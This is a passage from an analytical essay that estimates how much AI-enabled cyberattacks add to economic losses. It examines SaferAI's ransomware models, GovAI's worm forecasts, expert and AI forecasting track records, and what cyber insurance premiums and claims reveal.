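Multiplication also combines the errors in each input. Suppose a forecaster knows each of four inputs to within a factor of 3, so that an estimate of 10 gangs could mean anything from about 3 to 30. If the errors are independent, some estimates will probably be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the combined error then grows with the square root of the number of inputs. With four inputs it is twice the error in one, so the product is known to within a factor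 of 3², or 9. If all the errors go in the same direction, the product is known only to within a factor of 3⁴, or 81.

An estimate of $100 million has a range of $11 million to $900 million if the errors in its steps are independent, and $1.2 million to $8.1 billion if they move together.

The same test works for the published results for the AI of late 2025, where the 90 percent ranges correspond to errors of a factor of about 3.9 either way for the number of gangs, 2.9 for attempts, 5.9 for the chance of success and 2.6 for recovery cost. If these errors were independent, the total would be uncertain by a factor of about 14 either way, which matches the published range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. If they were perfectly correlated, the factor would be about 170, and the range would run from under $1 million to about $20 billion.

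Errors in the factors may well be correlated, because many of them have the same cause. An AI that turns out to be better at hacking than its benchmark scores suggest would probably attract more gangs, let each gang make more attempts and raise the chance of success. Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time captures some of this correlation, since an expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others, but it can't capture a mistake that all the experts make.

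Other errors offset each other. The historical estimate of 350 attempts came from dividing 35 successful attacks by a 10 percent success rate. If the true rate were 5 percent, the estimate would be 700 attempts, but multiplying the two would still give 35 successful attacks. Where records of successful attacks exist, estimating their number directly is more reliable than estimating attempts and success rate separately.

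The *ratio* of losses with AI to losses without it may also be more reliable than either total. If there are 30 gangs rather than 10, both totals triple but the ratio stays the same. This helps with Cowen's question, which was about additional costs, although getting a dollar figure still requires multiplying the ratio by a baseline.

Long chains of steps can also mislead because people may estimate each step as if the earlier ones told them nothing. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, from another debate about AI risk, notes that some people call this the "multi-stage fallacy". Suppose half of all firms are careless and half are careful, and attackers succeed at each of nine steps 95 percent of the time against careless firms and 55 percent of the time against careful ones. Using the average of 75 percent for all nine steps gives an overall chance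 of 7.5 percent. The true chance is about 32 percent, because an attacker who has passed several steps is probably inside a careless firm, where the rest are easy. Murray and colleagues rightly ask experts to assume success at the previous step, but the experts still have to work out what that success implies about the firm.

These ranges show uncertainty about average losses, not how much losses vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to allow for rare disasters when estimating an average, and suggest modelling the heavy tail separately. A government might care more about the chance that losses exceed $10 billion than about the average, and this kind of model doesn't yet estimate that chance.

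### Updating one part at a time

A model built on the AI of October 2025 goes out of date quickly. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity propose a way to keep revising the estimates from such models. They want thresholds for unacceptable risk to be quantitative, so that developers and governments can tell when they are getting close to one, but they don't propose a specific threshold.

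Their tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a node and arrows show which quantities affect which others. Every node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. Given new evidence about one node, the rules of probability determine how much to update the others.

Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their case study. They consider how attackers could use AI to make messages more convincing, tailor them to individuals, automate the systems behind a campaign and send more messages, and how defenders could use AI to block phishing. They aim to turn these qualitative points into variables that researchers can measure and then combine into an estimate of risk.

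An invented example shows how the updating works. Suppose phishing costs a country $100 million a year. Analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that AI doubles the share of people who fall for it, so they expect losses of $130 million. A trial then finds that AI-written messages fool twice as many people. Suppose a trial would produce this result 80 percent of the time if AI had this effect and 20 percent if it didn't. The probability that AI doubles phishing success rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63 percent, and expected losses rise to $163 million.

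The analysts can now add a node for email filters. If they are 90 percent sure that new filters will halve the number of victims, expected losses fall to about $90 million. They don't have to ask anyone again how AI affects the messages.

The analysts can also use the network to infer causes from results. Suppose losses after a year are still exactly $100 million. Either AI had no effect and the filters failed, or AI doubled the success rate and the filters halved it again. The second explanation is much more likely because the analysts were already fairly sure that the filters would work, so the probability that AI had its effect rises from 63 percent to 94 percent. Anyone who tried to settle Cowen's question by looking only at whether losses rose would wrongly conclude that AI made no difference.

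SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but simpler ones. Murray and colleagues can update their estimate of losses by entering a new benchmark score, but their networks don't contain enough information about how the steps affect one another to work backwards from success at one step to the chance of success at another.

More flexible networks require more numbers. A node with three causes that are each present or absent needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Someone also has to judge how likely each piece of evidence would be if AI had no effect, such as the 20 percent in the example. If that figure had been 60 percent, the trial would have raised the probability only from 30 to 36 percent. Updating corrects a poor starting estimate when evidence is plentiful and clear, but cybercrime data are often sparse and ambiguous.

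### Benchmarks, profits and defenders

The two benchmarks provide little evidence about many of the steps in an attack. Murray and colleagues use Cybench for ransom negotiation, partly because its cryptography puzzles may indicate how well an AI could help to lock files. They accept that neither benchmark suits this step. They had considered more than 20 benchmarks, but many used multiple-choice questions or used another AI to mark answers. SaferAI is now working to add simulated company networks and records of real incidents.

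Converting a score into a position on the difficulty scale introduces another error. The researchers' best result for BountyBench came from an OpenAI coding agent that solved five tasks, which they had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve those 14. It had solved only two of them, and the other three tasks it solved were much harder. The estimates are therefore based on a hypothetical AI that solves easy tasks more reliably than the real agent but can't solve the hardest tasks the real agent did.

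The models also leave out the effect of profit on the number of attacks. By the published numbers, each attempt brings in about $10,600 in expected ransom, or $8,400 after the ransomware group takes its share. If a gang spends $100,000 a month, a rough figure that Murray and colleagues consider plausible, each of its 200 attempts a year costs $6,000, leaving a profit of $2,400. If AI doubles the chance of success, the profit rises to about $10,900, more than four times as much. A model that multiplies the factors separately would show losses doubling, but if the extra profit also doubled the number of attempts, losses would quadruple.

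The experts could have allowed for this when they estimated the number of gangs and attempts, and some may have. SaferAI's researchers agree that the effect is real and that they could add links between the factors. They haven't because experts would have to estimate another number for each link, and a bad estimate might do more harm than leaving the link out. I find this reasonable for weak links, but the link between profit and the number of attacks is too important to omit.

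Defenders also respond, by spending more on security and using AI to find flaws. Murray and colleagues hold defences constant because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. That may be true of a small firm with a part-time technician, but it is less convincing for a bank, and constant defences are a strong assumption over the two or three years that Cowen asked about. This assumption pushes the estimate up, while ignoring how profits attract attackers pushes it down, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

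Researchers could instead skip the steps and ask experts directly how much damage a new AI will do. The experts could then allow for profits, defenders and anything else they think important. SaferAI's researchers reply that specialists find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily, while people who answer a broad question may have different attacks in mind. But if experts agree about every step and still disagree about total losses, some of them must reject the formula the researchers chose to connect the two.

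Asking experts about both the individual steps and the total damage would help locate the disagreement. If an expert's answers about the steps imply losses of $260 million but the expert directly predicts $2 billion, the researchers can ask what the model has left out. SaferAI hopes to use both approaches in future.

### The comparison with nuclear power

SaferAI's researchers compare their work with WASH-1400, a study of reactor accidents that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Regulators had earlier argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. By 1966 experts had realised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators had to show that severe accidents were sufficiently unlikely. WASH-1400 was the first systematic attempt to calculate the probabilities of such accidents.

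Critics attacked the study, and the commission withdrew part of its support in 1979. The Three Mile Island accident that year developed from the kind of minor failures that the study had identified as a major source of risk. Regulators had neglected such failures in favour of spectacular ones. Calculations of this type later became the basis of nuclear safety regulation, including a limit of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

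This history is a reason to publish imperfect models. Because Murray and colleagues wrote down their reasoning, a reader can find the confusion over LockBit's affiliates and work out that it might change the answer nearly sixfold. A statement that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware can't be checked this way. The history is also a reason to look at which steps matter most before looking at the total. In the SaferAI models, AI helps most with breaking in, running malicious code, and the final locking or disruption of systems, but the pattern varies from model to model and depends mainly on simulated experts.

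The comparison with engineering gives less reason to expect accurate totals. Unlike valves, criminals change their methods when defenders block the old ones. Engineers can also measure how often a type of pump breaks down and apply the result to similar pumps for years. An attacker's chance of getting through a firm's defences can change within months, as it did when new OpenAI models succeeded against a test network where the previous model had failed every time.

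Cyber models could in principle be tested sooner than reactor models because they predict more frequent events. With 400 reactors, one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years means one every 25 years, so it takes decades to learn whether the estimate is right. The small-firm ransomware model predicts 128 successful attacks a year even without AI. If someone could count them all, a rise of 50 percent would stand out from chance within a year. The count would have to include victims who don't disclose attacks, and investigators would have to tell a gang of ten from a criminal working alone, so a test would probably need a broader scenario than the one Murray and colleagues chose. SaferAI hasn't yet tested its models against real incidents and has asked organisations that hold incident data to help.

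## Forecasts by experts, superforecasters and AI systems

A forecaster can estimate each step of an attack or estimate the total cost directly. Halstead and Righetti (2026) did both in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for GovAI. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next. They studied worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. With the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters.

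### Why destructive worms are rare

WannaCry and NotPetya, both released in 2017, may be the most economically damaging cyberattacks so far. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost $1 billion to $4 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both worms relied on exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that America's National Security Agency had developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploits in April that year, and North Korea and Russia had used them in worms by the end of June.

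Halstead and Righetti call code of this quality an "elite exploit". It works on more than 10 million systems without any action by the victim and lets an attacker run programs with administrator privileges or higher. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one. Amateurs released many worms before 2005, when security was weaker, so plenty of people would probably release them today if they could. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the scarcity of elite exploits is the main thing stopping them.

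The leak also provides some evidence against that conclusion. Anyone could download the exploits, yet no amateur or criminal gang built a comparably destructive worm before most systems had the fix, so the other steps in building one must be fairly hard too. Halstead and Righetti accept this, but expect that an AI able to write elite exploits would probably help with those steps as well.

A future worm could do much more damage than WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. A researcher largely stopped WannaCry after about seven hours by registering a web address that acted as an off switch, and NotPetya's makers had aimed it at Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think either worm could have done around $100 billion of damage without those limits. Security has improved since, so they use $150 billion as a rough upper bound today, based on scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's.

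### Capability, willingness and damage

Their risk model has only three factors. For each of five classes of attacker, they multiply the probability that its members can build such a worm by the probability that at least one of them would release it. If the result for class *i* is *p*ᵢ, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ). They multiply this by the damage from one attack. They ignore later attacks in the same year, because the first could lead either to better defences or to imitators.

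The table gives the probabilities in percent for a year without further AI progress. Each cell lists the authors' estimate, then the median expert's, then the median superforecaster's.

| Attacker | Can write an elite exploit | Can build the rest of the worm | At least one would release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 99 / 90 / 99 |
| Professional hacker | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5 | 8 / 0 / 7 | 85 / 85 / 99 |
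| Ten experienced hackers | 6 / 1 / 25 | 33 / 5 / 50 | 4 / 60 / 90 |
| 100 state hackers | 33 / 27 / 70 | 100 / 55 / 95 | 4 / 57 / 18 |
| 1,000 state hackers | 95 / 94 / 95 | 100 / 98 / 99 | 3 / 35 / 5 |

Putting these numbers into the formula gives a yearly chance of an attack of about 4 percent for the authors, 26 percent for the superforecasters and 38 percent for the experts. The historical rate since 2009 is about 13 percent. Most of the gap between the authors and the experts comes from the last column. All three groups agree that the strongest states could build such a worm, but the experts' estimate of the chance that one of those states would release it is about twelve times the authors' estimate. More technical testing of AI models wouldn't settle that disagreement.

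Individual estimates also varied widely around the medians. For every class of attacker, estimates of willingness ranged from near zero to more than 60 percent. Some experts gave a team of 100 state hackers a 1 to 5 percent chance of being able to write an elite exploit, while others gave it more than 50 percent.

Halstead and Righetti then asked for forecasts conditional on a study at the end of 2025 finding that the best AI let 25 percent of moderately skilled hackers, working alone and full-time for three months, develop elite exploits. Respondents also had to assume that anyone could download the AI and that it had no safeguards. Under these conditions, the model implies that expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The 90 percent intervals for expected damage span a factor of 10 to 100.

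The formula handles large groups of attackers poorly because it treats all members of a class as equally capable. Suppose there are 10,000 professional hackers, AI lets a quarter of them write elite exploits, and 8 percent of those can build the rest of the worm, leaving 200 capable people. The chance that at least one of the 200 would release a worm is 18 percent if one hacker in 1,000 would do so, and 87 percent if one in 100 would. The formula gives 2 percent in both cases, because at least one of the 10,000 is almost certainly willing, so it multiplies 25 percent by 8 percent by 100 percent. Respondents may have allowed for this in their conditional estimates. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate number for the size of each group might have been better.

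### Direct estimates of the damage

The survey also asked for the totals directly. The baseline in the table again assumes no further AI progress, so it isn't quite a forecast of what respondents expected. Halstead and Righetti report that the chance of a $10 billion worm rose by a factor of 3.5 for the median expert and 3 for the median superforecaster, and the baseline percentages shown here are calculated from those ratios.

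| Forecast for 2026 | Baseline | If AI provides elite exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10 billion worm, experts | about 12% | 41% |
| Chance of a $10 billion worm, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti find the baseline damage figures implausible, since destructive worms have cost only about $1 billion a year on average since 2009. The respondents' other answers also imply lower damage. Halstead and Righetti combined the baseline chances of a $10 billion worm with a damage range of $10 billion to $100 billion, and got expected losses of $2.4 billion a year from the experts' answers and about $1 billion from the superforecasters'. That calculation covers only the first large worm, but the largest attacks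 should account for most of the damage.

The method used to calculate the totals probably explains much of the gap. Respondents gave a probability for each range of damage, and the researchers multiplied each probability by the damage and added up the results. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1 percent chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the yearly average. Few people can tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, but choosing one over the other can change the total by billions of dollars.

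The relative increases are more consistent. Both groups thought elite exploits would raise the chance of a very large worm and the expected damage by roughly three to five times. However, these ratios come from very few people. Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people to take part. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered the first round in July and August 2025, though two of the experts answered a shortened version. The second round, which supplied the estimates of capability and willingness, had 13 superforecasters but only four experts. The experts were people the researchers could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report. Unlike the participants in SaferAI's Delphi study, they could not discuss and revise their answers. Halstead and Righetti therefore describe the figures as guides to the order of magnitude.

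Answering Cowen also requires multiplying a conditional forecast by the probability of its condition. The median expert's figures put the added cost of AI that provides elite exploits at $52 billion a year, about half of the $100 billion Cowen cited. If the probability of such AI were 20 percent, the expected added cost would be about $10 billion a year. The median respondents expected such AI around 2030, but Halstead and Righetti now think that date was probably too late.

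Cowen had also invited estimates for different policies. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought the risk would be lower if developers kept their models private and trained them to refuse requests for exploits, or if selected defenders got the unrestricted model four months before everyone else. Individuals disagreed widely about how much either policy would help, and several doubted that four months was long enough to repair so much software.

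### Any AI disaster, and reported cybercrime

A high probability of an AI-driven disaster may be of little help in estimating the cost of cyberattacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, and the median member of the public 35 percent.

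The question covered more than cyberattacks. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. A train crash caused by faulty AI software would count if it killed 50 people, even if the financial damage was small. The question also covered a much longer period than Cowen's. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. For the median expert, this implies about a 16 percent chance of such an event by 2031, from all causes combined.

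The same survey had a question much closer to Cowen's. The institute asked what losses cybercrime victims would report to the FBI if AI progressed slowly or rapidly up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference |
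|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 24% |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 43% |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 52% |

Anyone can check these forecasts against the FBI's yearly totals, though only for the scenario that comes closest to what happens. If the 43 percent difference for 2028 also held for the $200 billion that individuals lose worldwide in the GovAI baseline, rapid progress would add about $86 billion a year. That is close to Cowen's $100 billion, but most of the $86 billion would come from fraud rather than break-ins, and it excludes whatever AI adds to losses in the slow scenario.

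Both forecasts imply slower growth than in the recent past. Reported losses doubled in three years, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Someone who extended that trend to 2031, without assuming anything about AI, would forecast losses of about $84 billion, well above the median expert's forecast even for rapid progress. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses in the rapid scenario would be $93 billion or more. They may have forecast slower growth because they expected fraud to run into limits, or because they thought part of the earlier rise came from victims reporting more.

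The difference between the two scenarios may partly reflect factors other than AI's effect on crime. For example, a world with rapid AI progress might also be richer, and so have more money to steal. Respondents would have to hold such factors constant to isolate AI's effect, and no one can tell from the FBI's totals whether they did.

### The estimates Cowen linked

In his August post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen linked to several estimates but said very little about how they were made. He called one partial and realistic, but modest compared with the alarm he was seeing, and admitted that he didn't know how many incidents it covered. For the extra $100 billion, he gave only the total and the 20 percent increase.

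Those two numbers match the hypothetical increase that Lukosiute and colleagues calculated, which also appears in GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*. If Cowen's figure came from that calculation, it originated as a hypothetical rather than a prediction.

Brad Carson, a former US congressman, had used AI agents to produce his estimates. Cowen welcomed this and wrote that Carson was wrong to think the two of them disagreed, but he didn't repeat Carson's numbers. Cowen also linked to estimates by superforecasters, without giving a figure or saying what they had forecast.

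Expressing every estimate as a share of GDP, as Cowen wanted, would make their sizes easier to compare, but the estimates would still measure different things. Halstead and Righetti include the sales that a worm's victims and their suppliers lose, while GovAI leaves business interruption out of its $500 billion figure.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasts about AI and hacking are old enough to check. Epoch AI analysed the predictions that 421 people made for 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. One question asked about the best AI score on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI later used in its risk models. That score was 35 percent when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 62 percent and the actual score was 82 percent, so the median forecast anticipated a little over half of the gain.

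Half of these forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. The group was almost exactly right about a mathematics benchmark and somewhat too optimistic about a programming one, so its low Cybench forecasts don't show a general tendency to underestimate AI. Some forecasters thought that developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, and others called the benchmark hard without extending the existing trend.

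On the survey's other cyber question, forecasters gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, which it did. That counts slightly in their favour, but predicting a company's assessment of its models is different from predicting harm. They did worse on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised total of $16 billion, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI suggests that real-world effects may be harder to forecast than benchmarks partly because there is less good data to extrapolate from.

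The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) is a forecasting question about critical infrastructure in the G20 countries. It opened in December 2025, and 67 people made 327 forecasts over about six months. Their final combined probability of such an attack was 4 percent, and no qualifying attack took place before 1 July 2026.

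Under the question's criteria, an attack counted as AI-enabled even if AI only wrote the messages used to trick employees, and a two-hour outage was enough disruption. But a government, security company or similar body had to link the attack to a state, and spying without disruption didn't count. In November 2025 Anthropic had disclosed a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. A similar campaign during the question's six months would not have changed the answer.

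The 4 percent was the last forecast before the question closed. By then almost no time remained for an attack, so a low number was easy to justify. The December forecasts would be a better test, but they would still provide only one result, and the initiative has ended, so it will not add more.

### Why rare events are slow to test forecasters

A year without a major worm is only weak evidence about which of two quite different forecasts is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a $10 billion worm a 12 percent chance each year and another gives it 5 percent, as experts and superforecasters respectively did in the GovAI survey. A year without such a worm has an 88 percent probability under the first forecast and 95 percent under the second, so it favours the second by only 1.08 to 1. It would take about 39 such years in a row to favour the second forecast by 20 to 1. A single worm would favour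 the first by 2.4 to 1 and cancel out about 11 years without one.

Asking forecasters many questions at once gives only a limited check on their accuracy. Suppose a group gives 100 attacks a 4 percent chance each, and four of them happen. The forecasts look perfectly accurate, but if the true chance had been 8 percent each, four or fewer attacks would still have happened about 9 percent of the time. This calculation also assumes that the attacks are independent. If one new AI model makes all 100 more likely, the forecasters may look accurate for years and then be badly wrong on many questions at once.

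Conditional forecasts take even longer to score, because nobody can score them unless the condition comes true. Small details of wording can also exclude an event that seems to be what the forecasters had in mind. In the May and June survey, experts and superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

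Forecasters can build a track record faster on common events, such as the FBI's yearly total or the number of organisations breached in a single campaign. Someone who predicts these well has shown some understanding of cybercrime. It's less clear that the skill carries over to predicting a $10 billion worm, which depends on the intentions of a few states and on flaws that nobody has found yet.

### AI systems as forecasters

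AI systems now forecast almost as well as the best human forecasters, and far more cheaply. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, describes programs that guide an ordinary AI model through a long research process. One of them, from FutureSearch, took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7 percent chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, citing 212 sources. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. A team of human superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

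Forecasters can agree on a question about 2040 and all be wrong. Better evidence of accuracy comes from Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems forecast the same events. In a recent tournament of about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and Preseen's AI system came third. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31 points on Metaculus's scale in July, against 36 for the site's top professionals. AI models had been gaining about 0.9 points a month, and at that rate they would close the gap around the end of 2026. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be.

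These tournaments mostly ask about elections, wars and other events that will be settled within months. There is much less evidence about forecasts of long-term or very unusual events. When Astral Codex Ten asked the two systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centres, they gave 1 percent and 2.2 percent. Astral Codex Ten was more hopeful, because the question was probably outside what the systems were good at. That may be right, and a large increase in cyber losses caused by AI is also unlike most of the questions on which these systems have proved themselves.

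Their low price allows much more detailed questions about cyber costs. At $8 each, 1,000 forecasts would cost $8,000, a little less than SaferAI's study of one ransomware scenario with nine experts did. Someone could request forecasts of FBI-reported losses in 2028 under each of several policies, repeat the questions every month, and check whether the answers are consistent. If a system forecasts that AI will double the number of break-ins but that total losses will stay the same, the reasons it gives should explain the difference. Agreement among several AI systems would be weaker evidence than agreement among several independent experts, because the systems often share underlying models and use the same reports. Problems in those reports, such as the $100 billion figure that may never have been a forecast, would also affect the systems' answers.

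## What insurance premiums and share prices reveal

Insurers and investors lose money when they misjudge cyber risk, and survey respondents usually don't, so insurance premiums and share prices might be better evidence than a forecast. Cowen wanted numbers tied to market data. In a September 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, he started from a forecast by Munich Re, a German company that insures businesses and other insurers. Munich Re expected the world's cyber insurance market to grow from nearly $15 billion in 2025 to about $28 billion in 2030, or about 13 percent a year. Cowen reasoned that if spending on cyber insurance nearly doubled, cyber costs in general might very roughly double too.

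He combined this with an estimate by the AI model Claude that cyber costs in the United States are now $100 billion to $300 billion a year. If those costs doubled, the increase would equal about 0.3 to 1 percent of American GDP.

Cowen acknowledged that he was relying on an industry's estimates rather than actual prices. He also quoted a forecast by the insurance broker Aon that nearly 20 percent of attacks would involve generative AI by 2027, and noted that those attacks might be especially costly. He offered two readings of the 13 percent, and the forecast fits both because it stops in 2030. Costs might rise at that rate until defence catches up, or they might keep rising until the economy collapses or people return to life before digital technology.

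The calculation gives the growth of all cyber costs, but Cowen originally asked about the part that AI adds. Premiums were growing fast before AI models could break into networks. Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) puts average growth at 15 percent a year from 2020 to 2030 and notes that growth has slowed over the past three years.

Munich Re has also lowered its long-term forecast for cyber insurance premiums, even as AI models became far better at hacking. In April 2025 it expected premiums of $16.3 billion that year and more than $32 billion by 2030, according to Insurance Journal (2025). It has since cut the 2030 figure by at least an eighth. Using these forecasts to measure the danger from AI attacks would therefore have suggested that it was shrinking.

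Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* projects less growth, with premiums of $16.4 billion in 2026 and $17.1 billion in 2027. It reports that premiums have grown about 5 percent a year since 2022. If that rate continued, the market would reach about $20 billion in 2030, and Cowen's method would imply that cyber costs rise by a third instead of nearly doubling.

### More insurance without more risk

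Total premiums equal the number of buyers times the average cover each one buys times the price per unit of cover. They can double because more firms buy insurance, even if the frequency and cost of attacks stay the same.

Munich Re sees the potential for growth in new buyers. In Munich Re's *Cyber Insurance*, an interview from July 2026, its cyber chief Jürgen Reinhart said that the industry was failing to reach firms without cover. A third of respondents to the company's survey said nobody had ever offered them any. Swiss Re estimates that only 10 to 20 percent of small and medium-sized firms have cyber insurance, and 5 to 10 percent of the very smallest. These firms pay $4.9 billion in premiums. If three times as many of them bought the same policies at the same price, total premiums worldwide would rise from $16.4 billion to about $26 billion, close to Munich Re's forecast for 2030, even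 if the number of attacks did not increase.

Premiums can also fall while attacks increase. In the US, the number of claims rose by about two thirds over 2024 and 2025, while premiums fell slightly. Business Insurance's *Cyber insurance premiums fall in U.S. for first time, up globally* reports that premiums fell by 7 percent in 2024 and claims rose by almost 40 percent. In 2025 claims rose by another 20 percent and premiums by only 3.5 percent, according to state regulators' figures in Hinton's *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (2026). The rating agency AM Best attributes even that small increase to the insurer Beazley moving business from an offshore company to the US, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026).

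The claims figures are also hard to interpret. Claims per policy fell in 2025 because the number of policies rose by a third, and most of the new ones were small additions to other business insurance. Such additions make up 63 percent of policies but only 4 percent of premiums.

A better measure would follow the cost of claims from similar customers. Hinton gives figures from the insurer Chubb for companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. In 2024 they made about 15 claims per 100 policies, at an average of $2.2 million each. In 2025 they made 10 claims per 100 policies, at an average of $4.4 million each. The cost per 100 policies rose by a third, from $33 million to $44 million. These figures reflect a few large claims at one insurer and don't separate AI from other causes, but the cost per 100 policies can't rise merely because more firms bought insurance.

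### Why cover became cheaper

The price of a given amount of cyber cover has been falling since the third quarter of 2023, according to an index by the insurance broker Marsh cited by Dyson (2026). Swiss Re puts the worldwide fall at about 13 percent in 2025 and 5 percent in 2026. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan warned in October that AI had raised cyber risk tenfold, but Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, found no sign of this in insurance prices.

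Insurers base premiums on the claims they expect, but competition and the supply of capital also affect what they can charge. Reinhart at Munich Re thinks that some rivals underestimate claims that emerge slowly, and that insurers backed by venture capital cut prices because their investors care more about size than profit. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* is more reassuring. It says most insurers still make money because they have dropped or repriced their worst customers and required better security from the rest, and because customers now detect attacks and recover faster. Both explanations are probably partly right, so prices have probably fallen both because security has improved and because the market has excess capital.

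Cyber policies usually last a year, so their prices are a poor guide to events two or three years away. An insurer that expects attacks to triple in 2029 does not need to charge for them in 2026. Price changes also take time to affect total premiums. If insurers had raised prices by 50 percent on 1 November 2026, only firms renewing in the last two months would have paid more that year. If renewals were spread evenly over the year, total premiums for 2026 would have risen by about 8 percent.

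The attacks of October 2026 tested how quickly the market responds. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026), Marsh's clients reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of the month, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, and Marsh attributed a significant number of them to AI. The same article cites a forecast by the research company GlobalData that premiums will grow by 10 percent in 2027, up from 6.9 percent in 2026. Rosanes's *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline* (2026) reported on 8 December that S&P expected American prices to rise in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, with European prices still under pressure.

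Insurers' statements about AI changed during the autumn. In its report, Swiss Re described AI-related claims as still limited and said it expected AI mainly to amplify existing risks. Munich Re's *Cyber insurance* (2026) predicted that AI agents would make attacks more frequent but not much more severe in the near term. By mid-November the insurer Coalition was warning that AI attacks could raise claims and premiums (Underhill 2026, in *Coalition*). None of these insurers gave a figure for the extra cost.

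### Losses that insurers do not pay

Insurance covers only about 1 percent of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents, according to an estimate in *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a study for international financial regulators. A rough check gives a similar figure. If insurers worldwide paid out 53 cents of each dollar of premium in 2025, as American insurers did, they paid about $8 billion, or 1.6 percent of GovAI's $500 billion baseline.

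Many of the losses that people worried about AI fear most are uninsured. Currat and colleagues list common exclusions for war, hostile acts by states, physical damage, and failures of infrastructure such as power grids and undersea cables. Lloyd's of London has issued guidance on excluding attacks that may be state-backed, even outside a war, because such attacks could spread to too many customers at once. Policies often cover an outage at a supplier only if they name that supplier, and coverage for theft and fraud usually has a low limit.

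The share of a cyberattack's cost that insurers pay depends on how their policies are worded. Victims of the 2017 NotPetya worm made about 85 percent of their insured claims, by value, under property policies that neither explicitly included nor excluded cyberattacks. Insurers have since rewritten many of those policies to exclude cyberattacks, so a similar worm today could do more damage than NotPetya while insurers pay a smaller share of it. It is often unclear whether such exclusions will apply to AI attacks. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that RAND researchers found some insurers exclude losses caused by AI, while most policies don't mention them.

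Limits on cover have a similar effect. Large American companies buy an average of about $120 million of cover, according to Swiss Re, and about ten losses a year exceed that amount. If AI turned a $200 million loss into a $2 billion one, the insurer of a company with $120 million of cover would pay $120 million either way. Dyson reports that the big attacks of 2025, including the one on Jaguar Land Rover, did not raise premiums, partly because some victims had little or no insurance.

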